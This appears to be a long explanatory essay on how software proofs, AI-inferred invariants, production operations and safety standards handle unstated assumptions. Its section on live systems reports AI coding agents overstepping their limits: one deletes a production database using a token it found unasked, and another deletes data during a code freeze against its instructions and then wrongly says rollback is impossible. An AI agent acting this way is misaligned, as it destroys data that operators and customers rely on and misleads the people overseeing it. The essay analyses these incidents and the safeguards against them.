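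The libraries were already part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service for fuzz testing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each library has small test programs that feed an input to one part of it. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, the project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then wrote the proofs. The proofs total about 180 million lines for the checker Rocq. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Because Rocq checks the proofs, a person has to read only the theorem.

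According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem covers one test program and guarantees that for any input under 64 MB the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a failed assertion or a memory-safety error such as reading past the end of a buffer. Fuzz testing can't come close to covering every input, since there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs of exactly 100 bytes.

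The conditions are as important as the guarantee:

| Condition | What the theorem doesn't cover |
|---|---|
| The program runs a single thread | An application in which two threads use the library at once |
| The input is under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| The program is compiled for a RISC-V processor | The version on an ordinary PC, which consists of different machine instructions |
| The processor and Linux behave as the model describes | A faulty chip, or a system call that works differently in reality |
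| The test program makes the calls | An application that calls other functions, or the same ones in another order |

The last condition may be the easiest to overlook. The project covered 239 test programs, an average of about two per library, and an application may use a library in ways that its test programs do not.

The restriction to one type of processor comes from working on compiled code. A proof about the machine instructions doesn't depend on the compiler being correct, but each type of processor needs its own proof. This limit is more a matter of effort than of principle. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), published eight days after Anthropic's announcement, presents a proof that follows a complete Linux program on x86, the processor type in most PCs. Leip notes that x86 is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used.

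The theorem also doesn't guarantee correct output. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy it, unless the test program contained an assertion about the result. The project did prove more about one piece of software. Claude showed that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to the format's public standard, which already described what the code should do.

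Anthropic and Theorem chose a property that almost any program should have, and the people who wrote the fuzz tests had already chosen which parts of each library to run, so nobody had to ask the maintainers about their unwritten rules. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them. Choosing such a general property made it possible to cover 123 libraries. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow that certain inputs could trigger in libexpat, an XML parser. Claude repaired some libraries before proving them correct, so those proofs don't apply to the unrepaired copies that people already have.

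### Stating what one program should do

Properties specific to one program take more work to state. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents verified libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging app's protocol. One property they proved is forward secrecy, which means that a thief who steals a device's current keys still can't decrypt earlier messages. Cryptographers had defined such properties long before, so the project did not have to discover them.

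An agent guided by people wrote the specifications in Lean. Other agents then wrote the proofs without human help, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each step, confirmed it against the approved specification. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. Lean would catch a mistake in the proofs but not in the specifications or processor model, because those define what "correct" means. People therefore still have to check those 26,000 lines, which are about 1/250 the length of the proofs but as long as a substantial program.

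Keles (2026) worries about this remaining text in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Anyone can check a bug report by trying the input it describes, but a proof covers all inputs, and a mistake in a definition or in the processor model can undermine all of it. Keles is optimistic about verification but wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name which properties of which program they have proved. The theorem about 64 MB inputs shows why. "Claude verified the library" and "Claude proved that two test programs can't crash on RISC-V" describe the same work, but they would lead a customer to expect very different things.

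### Faults around the proofs

Several recent cases show faults outside the part that a proof covers. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in Lean that researchers at the security company Trail of Bits found with the help of GPT-5.6. The bug affected a function that extracts part of a text, and it appeared when a program requested one byte at an astronomically large position. Because of the bug, Lean displayed the check marks for a valid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem beside a few meaningless lines.

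The bug was in the runtime, the supporting code Lean uses to execute programs, not in the kernel. It affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. This matters beyond mathematics because Lean is also a programming language. A theorem about a Lean program treats cutting text as a mathematical function, but the finished program uses the runtime's implementation. If the two differ, a verified program can do something its proof rules out.

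A specification can also cover less than its announcement suggests. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. In a later analysis for the Ethereum Foundation, Cody Gunton found that the project had established strong security properties for some parts of the system. The project had known limitations, and researchers had since found gaps that nobody had listed.

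Category Labs, which is verifying its implementation of the Monad blockchain, found that a proof about a model of one feature could catch design mistakes but miss places where the C++ code departed from the model. The company therefore also proves properties of the code itself. One such proof exposed undefined behaviour (an operation for which the C++ standard defines no result) that an ordinary review by Claude had missed.

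### Inferring properties from test runs

The Signal project could use published security goals, and the 123 libraries had fuzz tests, but for most code nobody has written down a property to prove. A tool called Daikon can suggest properties from test runs, much as Engler and colleagues inferred kernel rules from what most callers in the source code do.

*Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) describes how Daikon finds likely invariants. Daikon has a fixed set of templates for simple relationships, such as one variable being no larger than another. It fills them with the variables available at the start and end of each function, runs the program's tests and discards every candidate that is false even once. Statistical checks then remove some candidates that were probably true by coincidence, and those that remain are the likely invariants.

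They are likely rather than certain because the tests may not include an input that breaks them. Suppose a function adds up the numbers from 1 to *n*, and its tests never use an *n* above 10. In every run, the result equals *n*(*n* + 1)/2 and is at most 55. The formula describes what the function does, but the limit of 55 is an accident of the tests, and nothing in the runs distinguishes the two. More tests help, but a tool that checks thousands of candidates will still report many such accidents.

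A proof checker can distinguish the two statements about the sum. A proof that uses a statement about a loop must show that the statement is true before the first pass, that each pass keeps it true, and that it implies the desired result at the end. Let *s* be the total after adding the first *i* numbers. The statement *s* = *i*(*i* + 1)/2 is true at the start, when both are zero. Adding the next number, *i* + 1, gives (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)/2, which is the same formula with *i* + 1 in place of *i*. The statement *s* ≤ 55 is also true at the start, but it fails on the eleventh pass, when the total rises from 55 to 66.

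Language models can propose such statements too. In *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025), the best pairing of a 2024 model and a prompt found a valid one for 78% of 210 problems. When a first attempt was wrong, the models repaired it in at most 16% of cases, even with the checker's feedback. Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries suggest that these figures are well out of date.

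A proof about the function alone can't expose some other accidental invariants. If Daikon had analysed the guidance software's data from Ariane 4 flights, it could have reported that the horizontal bias never exceeds 32,767, which was true only because of Ariane 4's trajectory.

### Asking a model for candidates

Arvan and colleagues built Oca, a tool that gets candidate conditions from a language model instead of templates. For the start and end of each method in a Java program, Oca prompts GPT-4.1 mini with the method's code and a description of its class to generate up to five candidates. It discards malformed ones, inserts the rest into the program as checks and runs the existing tests. It keeps a candidate if the tests evaluate it at least once and it is never false.

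In one example, a method in the Java framework Spring converts a collection into a single object. The model proposed that the method returns the collection unchanged if its type is already acceptable, which is an important part of what the method does. Daikon found only that the method doesn't modify one particular field.

Arvan and colleagues compared the two tools on open-source projects:

| | Oca | Daikon |
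|---|---|---|
| False positives in a sample of 50 | 9 (18%) | 38 (76%) |
| Bugs exposed, out of 25 | 9 | 4 |
| Running time | 566 minutes | 2,817 minutes |
| Disk space | 27 GB | 827 GB |

A false positive here is a statement that survived only because no test contradicted it. Two reviewers identified these without knowing which tool had produced each statement, and a third settled disagreements. The difference between the model and Daikon is much too large to be due to chance. It is also plausible, because a model can use names and comments to infer what the programmer meant, while Daikon has only the values from test runs. When the researchers also gave the model sample values from test runs, it sometimes proposed accidental properties of those values, such as numerical ranges.

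For each of the 25 bugs, both tools inferred invariants from the faulty program without the test that reveals the bug. A tool exposed the bug if running that test violated one of its invariants in the faulty program but not in the repaired one. One bug was in a method that computes a sum of squares, which can't be negative. Both tools inferred this, and the revealing test produced about −7 × 10⁻¹⁵ because of a rounding error. Oca's lead here is less certain than its lead on false positives, since four of its five additional bugs came from a single project. GPT-4.1 mini is a small model from 2025, so current models may well do better.

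Language models can evidently infer many unwritten rules from code, and testing code against those rules can reveal bugs. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had a Claude agent infer general properties that code should have and test them on many generated inputs. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, which many scientists use, although the researchers had to validate the findings extensively by hand. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find bugs that break software's implicit rules, usually without a crash that automatic tools would notice. The simplest of the four worked best.

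Inference has a limit that better models won't remove, because a property can be true of every run without being a requirement. The thread count in SkyWalking's old engine was one such property. Similarly, a prover can confirm that a function always returns its results in alphabetical order, but only the function's users know whether they rely on that order.

### Which assumptions a proof brings out

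Writing a proof can expose a hidden assumption. Proving that Ariane's conversion to 16 bits never overflows requires assuming a limit on the horizontal bias, so a proof checker would have rejected any proof that didn't state the limit. Like a written precondition, the limit would have helped only if someone had compared it with the new trajectory.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) see the same benefit in AI-assisted verification generally. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells such services. They consider AI with formal methods an excellent way to find bugs because it makes both people and models reason explicitly about assumptions. Their example is Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, who had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software kit's code into formal models. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed real bugs, including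 race conditions. They add that this doesn't prove the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

The choice of model determines which assumptions come up. Verdi's proof uses a mathematical model with no limit on stack memory, so the developers never had to assume there was enough. Similarly, someone could prove the four-step file save correct in a model where the power never fails, without noticing the missing `fsync`. The same proof would fail in a model that includes power cuts and lets the disk store changes in any order, and the developer would see why. But somebody has to think of power cuts to include them in the model, which matters more where certifiers accept a proof in place of some tests.

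Proofs that take little effort to write could help find gaps in a specification. After discovering the gap in IronFleet's specification, Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables parts of a program, for example by removing a statement, and reruns the verification. If the program still passes, the specification doesn't require whatever the missing part did. AI agents could now do this for much larger programs, redoing proofs where necessary, and give the developers a list of behaviours that no specification covers. The developers would have to decide which of them are requirements. But the list would contain only things the program already does. A save routine that never called `fsync` has no such call to remove, so this test would not reveal that it needs one.

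## Live systems: AI agents that changed production environments

A coding agent that works on a running service usually acts on its assumptions about the environment straight away, whereas the developers of a proof can list theirs. A wrong assumption can destroy a company's data within seconds. Several such incidents became public in 2025 and 2026, and for one of them both the customer and the hosting company published detailed accounts.

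### PocketOS: a database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle records, and it keeps its data with the cloud hosting company Railway. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes what happened on 24 April 2026. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the service for trying out changes, when it ran into credentials that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a service's data.

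To do this, the agent needed a token, a secret string that authorises requests to Railway's programming interface (API). It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also allowed every other operation, including deleting volumes. The agent sent a single deletion request with the volume's ID, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, which PocketOS's customers were using.

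When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether the environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. A model's explanation of an earlier action isn't a reliable record of what led to it, so this is weaker evidence than the request itself, which Railway confirmed. Neither company explained whether the environments shared the volume or the agent had picked the wrong ID.

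On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the backups were gone too, and the newest one Crane could restore was three months old. Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered all the data, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company also keeps disaster backups at another site. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and also delays the deletion of backups.

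Crane wrote that every Railway token gives unlimited access. Abdelwahab replied that tokens could be limited to one workspace, project or environment, but admitted that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. These limits only restrict where a token can act, not what it can do there. If the domains belonged to the production environment, as seems likely, a token limited to that environment might still have been able to delete its volume.

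### Unwritten, unread and ignored rules

Several facts and rules could each have stopped the agent, and they were in different places:

| Fact or rule | Where it was |
|---|---|
| The token could delete volumes | In Railway's permission system, with no warning when Crane created the token |
| The volume held production data | In PocketOS's Railway account |
| A deletion through the API was immediate | In Railway's API documentation |
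| Deleting a volume also deleted its backups | In Railway's documentation |
| Never guess, and never run destructive git commands unasked | In the agent's instructions |

The token's reach and the volume's contents were implicit constraints in the environment. The rules about immediate deletion and backups were implicit only to someone who hadn't read the documentation. People miss such rules too. Eleven days earlier, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgres volume lost* that they had used the same API call and deleted the wrong one of two volumes. A Railway employee replied that the documentation warned of permanent deletion. That warning was apparently incomplete, since Railway recovered PocketOS's data after an identical request.

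The agent also had an instruction never to guess, which applied here. Its instruction about destructive commands concerned git, so read literally it did not cover storage volumes.

An earlier incident is a clearer example of an agent ignoring its instructions. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a company that hosts and builds software, deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. SFist (2025) reported that Lemkin's instructions included "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Better documentation would not have prevented the deletion, and an agent with more rules to follow is more likely to break one.

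Missing knowledge did play a part afterwards. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that rolling back to an earlier state would not work, but he recovered the data. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, listed database changes as covered by rollbacks. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation of development and production databases "to prevent this categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. The separation protects production data even from an agent that ignores its instructions.

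### Two disputes about Amazon

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent Kiro change a live system. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption to Cost Explorer, which customers use to look up their cloud spending. Employees told the newspaper that the agent had the same permissions as the engineer operating it, and that the engineers had not required the usual approval from a second person.

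Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, and that the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions. Amazon had told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. The company has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

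These accounts are mostly compatible. Excessive permissions explain how Kiro could delete the environment but not why it did, and Amazon's statement doesn't address that. Neither Amazon nor the Financial Times has reported exactly what Kiro was asked to do or what information it had, so it is hard to judge whether an engineer would have done the same. Although the incident is good evidence about permissions, it is poor evidence about undocumented constraints, because Kiro may have lacked a fact about the system or may have made a bad decision with all the facts available.

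The second dispute concerns Amazon's shopping website, which had several outages in March 2026. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times. Business Insider's *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool* reported nearly 120,000 lost orders and 1.6 million website errors, and cited an internal review that named Amazon's AI tool Q as "one of the primary contributors". An outage on 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders. According to NDTV, which summarised Business Insider's reporting, someone had deployed a change without following the formal documentation and approval process.

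The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026), citing the newspaper, reported that Amazon removed that reference before the meeting. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

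This was probably the 2 March incident, since the internal review blamed Q for part of it. These reports do not connect AI with the much larger losses on 5 March.

If Amazon's explanation is right, the tool looked in the documentation and found an answer that was no longer true. Reading more of the same wiki would not necessarily help an agent avoid this. It would have to notice that the page was old or compare it with the running system. The kernel developer Tabba had the same trouble with a review guide that became wrong when the code changed. The tool's advice also went through an engineer, who evidently trusted it, before it affected the website.

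Amazon then began a 90-day "reset" for about 335 of its most important systems, requiring two reviewers for every change and more documentation. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. This denial contradicts the reported rule about senior engineers, but it is consistent with the two-reviewer rule if that rule applies to all changes, made with or without AI.

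### Why training cannot supply these facts

A token's random characters don't show what it permits. Its permissions are stored in the hosting company's records, as is the link between a volume's ID and a customer's database. Public code can't contain these facts for private companies, and it would be a security problem if it did. Such facts also change. A model that learned Railway's documentation in March 2026 would have been right that deletion through the API was immediate, but wrong a few weeks later.

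Training can teach a model which questions to ask, such as whether a token has too much access or a backup is on the same disk as the original, because many public discussions mention these problems. In September 2026, SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reported a case that required both general knowledge and knowledge of a particular disk. A junction is a folder that leads to another location, so a program that deletes everything inside it may delete files somewhere else. How junctions work is public knowledge, but an agent has to inspect the disk to find out where its junctions lead.

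Newer models still make this kind of mistake. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026), Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test database in July 2026 and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. One case is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a stronger model can lack the same sort of fact.

The PocketOS agent didn't need to know what the volume contained, however. Unlike the model in the first section's maintenance example, it could have stopped and reported the mismatched credentials, which would have been right in any case.

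Suppose that asking takes up ten minutes of a person's time and that deleting a production database costs 1,000 hours of work, or 60,000 minutes. If *p* is the probability that the volume holds production data, deleting it without asking is worthwhile only if

*p* · 60,000 < 10

so *p* must be below 1 in 6,000. An agent that has not checked can hardly be that certain. If an undo function reduces the damage to two hours of work, the threshold rises to 10/120, or 1 in 12. The numbers are invented, but they show why an undo function makes an agent's guesses so much less dangerous.

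The same difficulty affects proposals to give agents more responsibility for live systems. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses one by Boris Tane, who has founded a company based on it. Tane wants agents to respond first when a service breaks, fix what they can and call a person only for something "genuinely novel". Hochstein compares this to automating a control system with what may be the most complex software ever built, and expects strange failures. Tane's rule works only if the agent recognises when it can't handle a problem, and the agent at PocketOS treated an unfamiliar volume as routine. The proposal looks more reasonable for repairs that are easy to reverse.

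### Safeguards that don't depend on the agent

Narrow permissions are the most direct protection. An agent whose token can only edit domains can't delete a database, even if it acts on a wrong assumption about it. But somebody has to choose permissions for every task and update them as the task changes, and an engineer whose token is too narrow will be tempted to create a broad one. The people who set permissions can also be wrong about a system, as when the AWS engineer's role allowed more than expected.

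Delayed deletion protects data even when the permissions are wrong, but the hosting company has to store the data for another two days. This costs money and may be undesirable if the customer deleted the data for privacy reasons. The delay may also break old automated deployment scripts, which Abdelwahab notes had relied on the API carrying out each request immediately. By Hyrum's law, some of them may need the space or the name to be free at once. An undo function also doesn't help if nobody notices the loss in time, or if the damage consists of orders that customers never placed.

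Some systems collect an agent's changes and apply them only after a person approves the list. In May 2026, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) reported that Railway's own AI agent had erased a volume and that the agent had said so. Railway's automatic reply noted that the screenshots showed the changes as "Discarded", which meant they had never taken effect. The safeguard had worked, although the customer believed the data was gone. Someone has to take the time to read such lists carefully, and they protect only against changes made through a route that requires approval. Railway already had this feature in April, but the PocketOS agent sent its request straight to the API.

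For new code, companies can use a staged rollout, in which a change first reaches a small share of users or servers. If the faulty delivery times of 2 March had reached only 1% of customers, and Amazon had taken just as long to notice, it would have lost about 1,200 orders instead of 120,000. But Amazon might have taken longer to notice so few errors. A staged rollout can't protect a single database that all the servers share.

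The delay is risky when a change repairs a security flaw, because attackers can use the flaw in the meantime. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026, banks and the US National Security Agency blamed outages on rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also attributes some of the failures to such patches. This case is larger than the others, but AI's reported role in it was finding the flaws. An engineer who gets a correct warning about a flaw still has to find out what else on the system depends on the faulty code.

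Requiring a second person to approve each change brings in knowledge that the agent and its operator may lack, but it takes an experienced engineer's time, and AI tools increase the number of changes. A reviewer who has read the same outdated wiki won't catch the mistake, and one who approves dozens of changes a day may stop reading them closely. The outage of 5 March shows that review helps only if engineers can't skip it, so the deployment system should refuse any change that lacks approval.

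### How often AI-assisted changes cause incidents

There seems to be no public figure that compares incidents per AI-assisted change with incidents per ordinary change on similar systems. The available numbers measure other things. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, describes a report which suggests that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. That share depends heavily on how many changes each organisation makes. If each change causes an outage with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one outage in *n* changes is

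1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 80% of organisations have had at least one outage caused by an AI-assisted change, the outage rate per change depends on how many such changes each organisation made. The rate is about one in 620 if each made 1,000 changes, and about one in 62,000 if each made 100,000. Human programmers could produce the same 80% in either case.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without an attacker. The collection shows that PocketOS was not an isolated case, but it can't show how likely such damage is without a count of the tasks agents completed safely. Cyera sells security products for AI systems.

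Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but published no figures. The claim could be true even if AI contributed to the "trend of incidents" in the internal note. If AI tools let engineers make 50% more changes and each change is as safe as before, the number of incidents would rise by 50%. Amazon could test the claim by recording which changes involved AI and comparing their incident rate with that of similar changes made without it. The changes need to be similar because the tools will look safer than they are if engineers use them mainly for easy work.

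## Aircraft, car and plant software: what safety standards require to be written down

Major software safety standards, including DO-178C for aircraft, ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 61508 for industrial plant, require developers to write down their assumptions and check them before the product enters service. These industries follow such standards because a mistake is hard to contain once the product is in use. An undo function or a staged rollout can limit the damage when somebody acts on a wrong assumption about a website, but neither helps much with an airliner's brakes.

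In an invented example, a brake-control function keeps a wheel from locking by briefly releasing the brake when a sensor shows the wheel slowing too abruptly. Its designers assumed that each speed reading is less than 10 milliseconds old. With older readings, the function releases the brake too late and the wheel skids. The code depends on this limit but doesn't contain it, so the limit is an implicit constraint until somebody writes it down.

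### The brake in an aircraft

DO-178C, published in 2011, sorts software into levels A to E according to the worst effect a fault could have on the aircraft. Level A is the strictest, and Level E has no objectives to meet. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, base their guidance on DO-178C. It is an acceptable way to meet the European rules but not the only one, according to EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017).

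Developers start with requirements for the whole system, break them down into more and more specific ones for the software, and record which item each one came from. For the brake, the chain could look like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The wheels must not lock during braking |
| High-level software requirement | Release the brake within 20 ms of the start of a skid |
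| Low-level software requirement | Calculate the wheel's deceleration every 5 ms from the latest reading |
| Code | The routine that does this calculation |
| Test | Simulate a skid and check that the brake releases within 20 ms |

The links have to work in both directions. Engineers follow them down the chain to find requirements that no code fulfils or no test checks, and up it to find code that serves no requirement. On Ariane 5, the upward check might have drawn attention to an alignment function that the new rocket didn't need after lift-off. Modern Requirements, which sells software for managing requirements, says in its *DO-178C Compliance Guide* that auditors' findings most often start with broken links.

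Every link in the table is intact, but the 10 ms limit is missing. It enters the documents only if a developer adds a requirement such as "treat any reading older than 10 ms as invalid". DO-178C calls this a derived requirement because it comes from the software team's own work and doesn't follow directly from a requirement above it. Such requirements need an additional safety review because they may have no parent, according to *DO-178C Software Requirements for Avionics Engineers and Managers*, a guide from the training company AFuzion. The software developers must give derived requirements to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

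These assessors may know things about the aircraft that the programmers don't. They can find out whether the sensor and the data network always deliver a reading within 10 ms, and what happens to the aircraft if the software rejects the readings from several wheels at once. On Ariane 5, one group of engineers knew the largest number the code could accept and another knew the trajectory. A derived requirement is a formal way to bring such facts together.

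A programmer can follow DO-178C and still not notice the assumption. EASA's guidance helps by naming foreseeable sources of error, including arithmetic overflow, counters that wrap around, a full stack and timing problems. Arithmetic overflow led to the destruction of the first Ariane 5, a counter that returned to zero contributed to a Therac-25 overdose, and a full stack crashed the verified system Verdi. EASA recommends that developers identify a remedy for each source and specify the protection in the software requirements. For Levels A and B, it also recommends considering checks that stay active while the software runs.

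### Full test coverage without the missing check

DO-178C also requires developers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make each decision come out both true and false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

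Suppose the brake has two speed sensors and the code contains this decision:

`if (skid && (sensor1_valid || sensor2_valid)) release_brake();`

Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Skid | Sensor 1 valid | Sensor 2 valid | Brake released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
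| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether there is a skid, tests 1 and 3 only in the first sensor, and tests 3 and 4 only in the second. The outcome changes within each pair. A decision with *n* different conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests to show this for every condition, so ten conditions need at least 11, compared with 1,024 to test every combination.

If "valid" means only that a reading has arrived, these four tests achieve full coverage of a function that will use a reading 40 ms old, because the code has no condition on age to cover. Once a programmer adds `sensor1_age < 10`, MC/DC requires a pair of tests in which the age alone changes the outcome, so somebody has to simulate a late reading. Coverage rules are therefore good at getting developers to test conditions they have written, but they can't reveal a missing one.

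### A component for an unknown car

Suppose the supplier now wants to sell the same function to car makers. ISO 26262 bases its safety levels on how severe an injury could be, how often the dangerous situation occurs and how well the driver could control it. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, a vendor's guide, notes that no official conversion exists between these levels and those for aircraft. The supplier would need separate evidence for the car.

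The supplier also doesn't know which car the function will go into. ISO 26262 allows for this by letting the supplier develop the component as a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes a vehicle, writes down the safety requirements such a vehicle would have and the conditions the component needs, and develops the component to match. One condition might be that wheel-speed readings are less than 10 ms old. The car maker later has to check each assumption against the real vehicle. If one is false, it can change the vehicle, have the component changed, or show that the difference does no harm.

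A written assumption can still be incomplete. In one car, the sensor might need up to 4 ms to measure the speed and 3 ms to filter the signal, and the network up to 5 ms to deliver it. An engineer who finds a sensor delay of 7 ms in the data sheet approves the component because 7 ms is within the 10 ms limit. But the reading is up to 12 ms old when the brake software uses it. The supplier should have stated where the 10 ms begin and end, and that the limit applies to the slowest reading rather than the average one.

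Car makers often start from a model, an executable diagram of the control system, and use a conventional program to generate code from it. MISRA (2025), the consortium behind widely used rules for programming in C, explains that ISO 26262 then requires back-to-back testing, in which developers run the model and the generated code on the same test cases and compare the results. This form of differential testing, with the model as the reference, can expose mistakes in the translation. But if the simulated sensor responds instantly and the real one does not, the model and the code will agree in testing and the code can still fail in the car.

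### The safety manual in a plant

A plant operator might use the same function to stop a crane. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, requires the supplier of a component to provide a safety manual. The manual describes the component's safety functions, the exact version it applies to and the restrictions on its use. For the brake, it would include the 10 ms limit. The developers of seL4 do something similar by listing what the kernel's proofs assume.

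The manual may matter most long after installation. If a technician replaces a broken sensor eight years later with a cheaper one that takes 15 ms, the software is unchanged and still passes all its old tests. Everyone from the original project may have left by then. The warning would be in the manual, but the technician would have to read it. Railway's customers lost data partly because of rules that were in the documentation.

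### Unknown hazards and wrong requirements

In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed for the FAA the argument that meeting DO-178C's objectives should make software safe enough. They found that the argument depends heavily on two things that DO-178C takes for granted and that come from outside the software process: a sound safety assessment and sound system requirements. If the high-level requirements misstate what the system needs, a program can meet every one of them and still not do its job.

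The safety assessment can only cover hazards somebody has thought of. Suppose the aircraft's network slows down whenever a mechanic leaves a diagnostic device connected. If nobody thinks of this, no requirement will address it, and the links between requirements, code and tests will still look complete.

A requirement can also be in all the documents and still be wrong. Perhaps the designers calculated the 10 ms limit for a dry runway. On a wet one, the tyre has less grip, so the wheel locks faster and the function would need readings less than 6 ms old. The requirement, the code and the tests would all still use 10 ms. An auditor who checks whether the documents agree would miss the error, because finding it takes somebody who knows how tyres behave on a wet runway.

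DO-178C requires developers to check that the high-level requirements are accurate, but Holloway and Graydon found no definition of "accurate" in it. The strictness of the check also depends on the software's level. Developers must show that the high-level requirements are compatible with the target computer only at Level B and above.

Some of the reasoning behind the standard is also undocumented. In many places, Holloway and Graydon found no explanation of why a set of objectives should be sufficient. The committee behind DO-178C had tried to write a complete rationale. Its members largely agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they didn't agree on why. A company that wants to replace a prescribed method with an AI tool therefore can't always find out what the method was meant to catch.

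### AI-written code for industrial controllers

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write programs for the controllers that run conveyors, lifts and grippers in factories. Each of the 100 tasks came with a simulated plant. The program read the plant's sensors and sent commands, and the machinery responded with realistic delays, changing the sensor readings. The team ran each program under several conditions, such as different response times, giving 473 combinations of task and condition. The models wrote each program in one attempt, without tools or corrections, and the team repeated this three times.

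GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of cases on both easy and medium tasks, but in only 24.5% on hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. The results for the hard tasks include how often programs broke a safety rule, for instance by moving a machine when it wasn't allowed to:

| Model | Motion: success | Motion: safety violation | Handling: success | Handling: safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
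| GPT-5.5 | 16.0% | 65.1% | 27.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.8% | 63.0% | 22.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.9% | 75.0% | 17.2% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 72.5% | 4.4% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.0% | 50.0% | 1.6% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 37.5% | 0.0% | 57.1% |

GPT-4o's relatively low figure for violations on motion tasks isn't a sign of caution. The violation rate leaves out programs that never ran.

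One generated program closed a gripper, waited for a fixed time and then raised the lift. When the gripper needed longer, the lift rose without the workpiece. The fixed wait resembles the brake's 10 ms assumption, except that here the specification gave the range of response times and the meaning of each sensor. Four practitioners had checked whether the specifications contained enough information, and the team revised 18 of them as a result. The reference programs succeeded under all 473 combinations without a safety violation. The constraints the models broke were in the specifications they were given, so their failures were mostly in ordinary programming.

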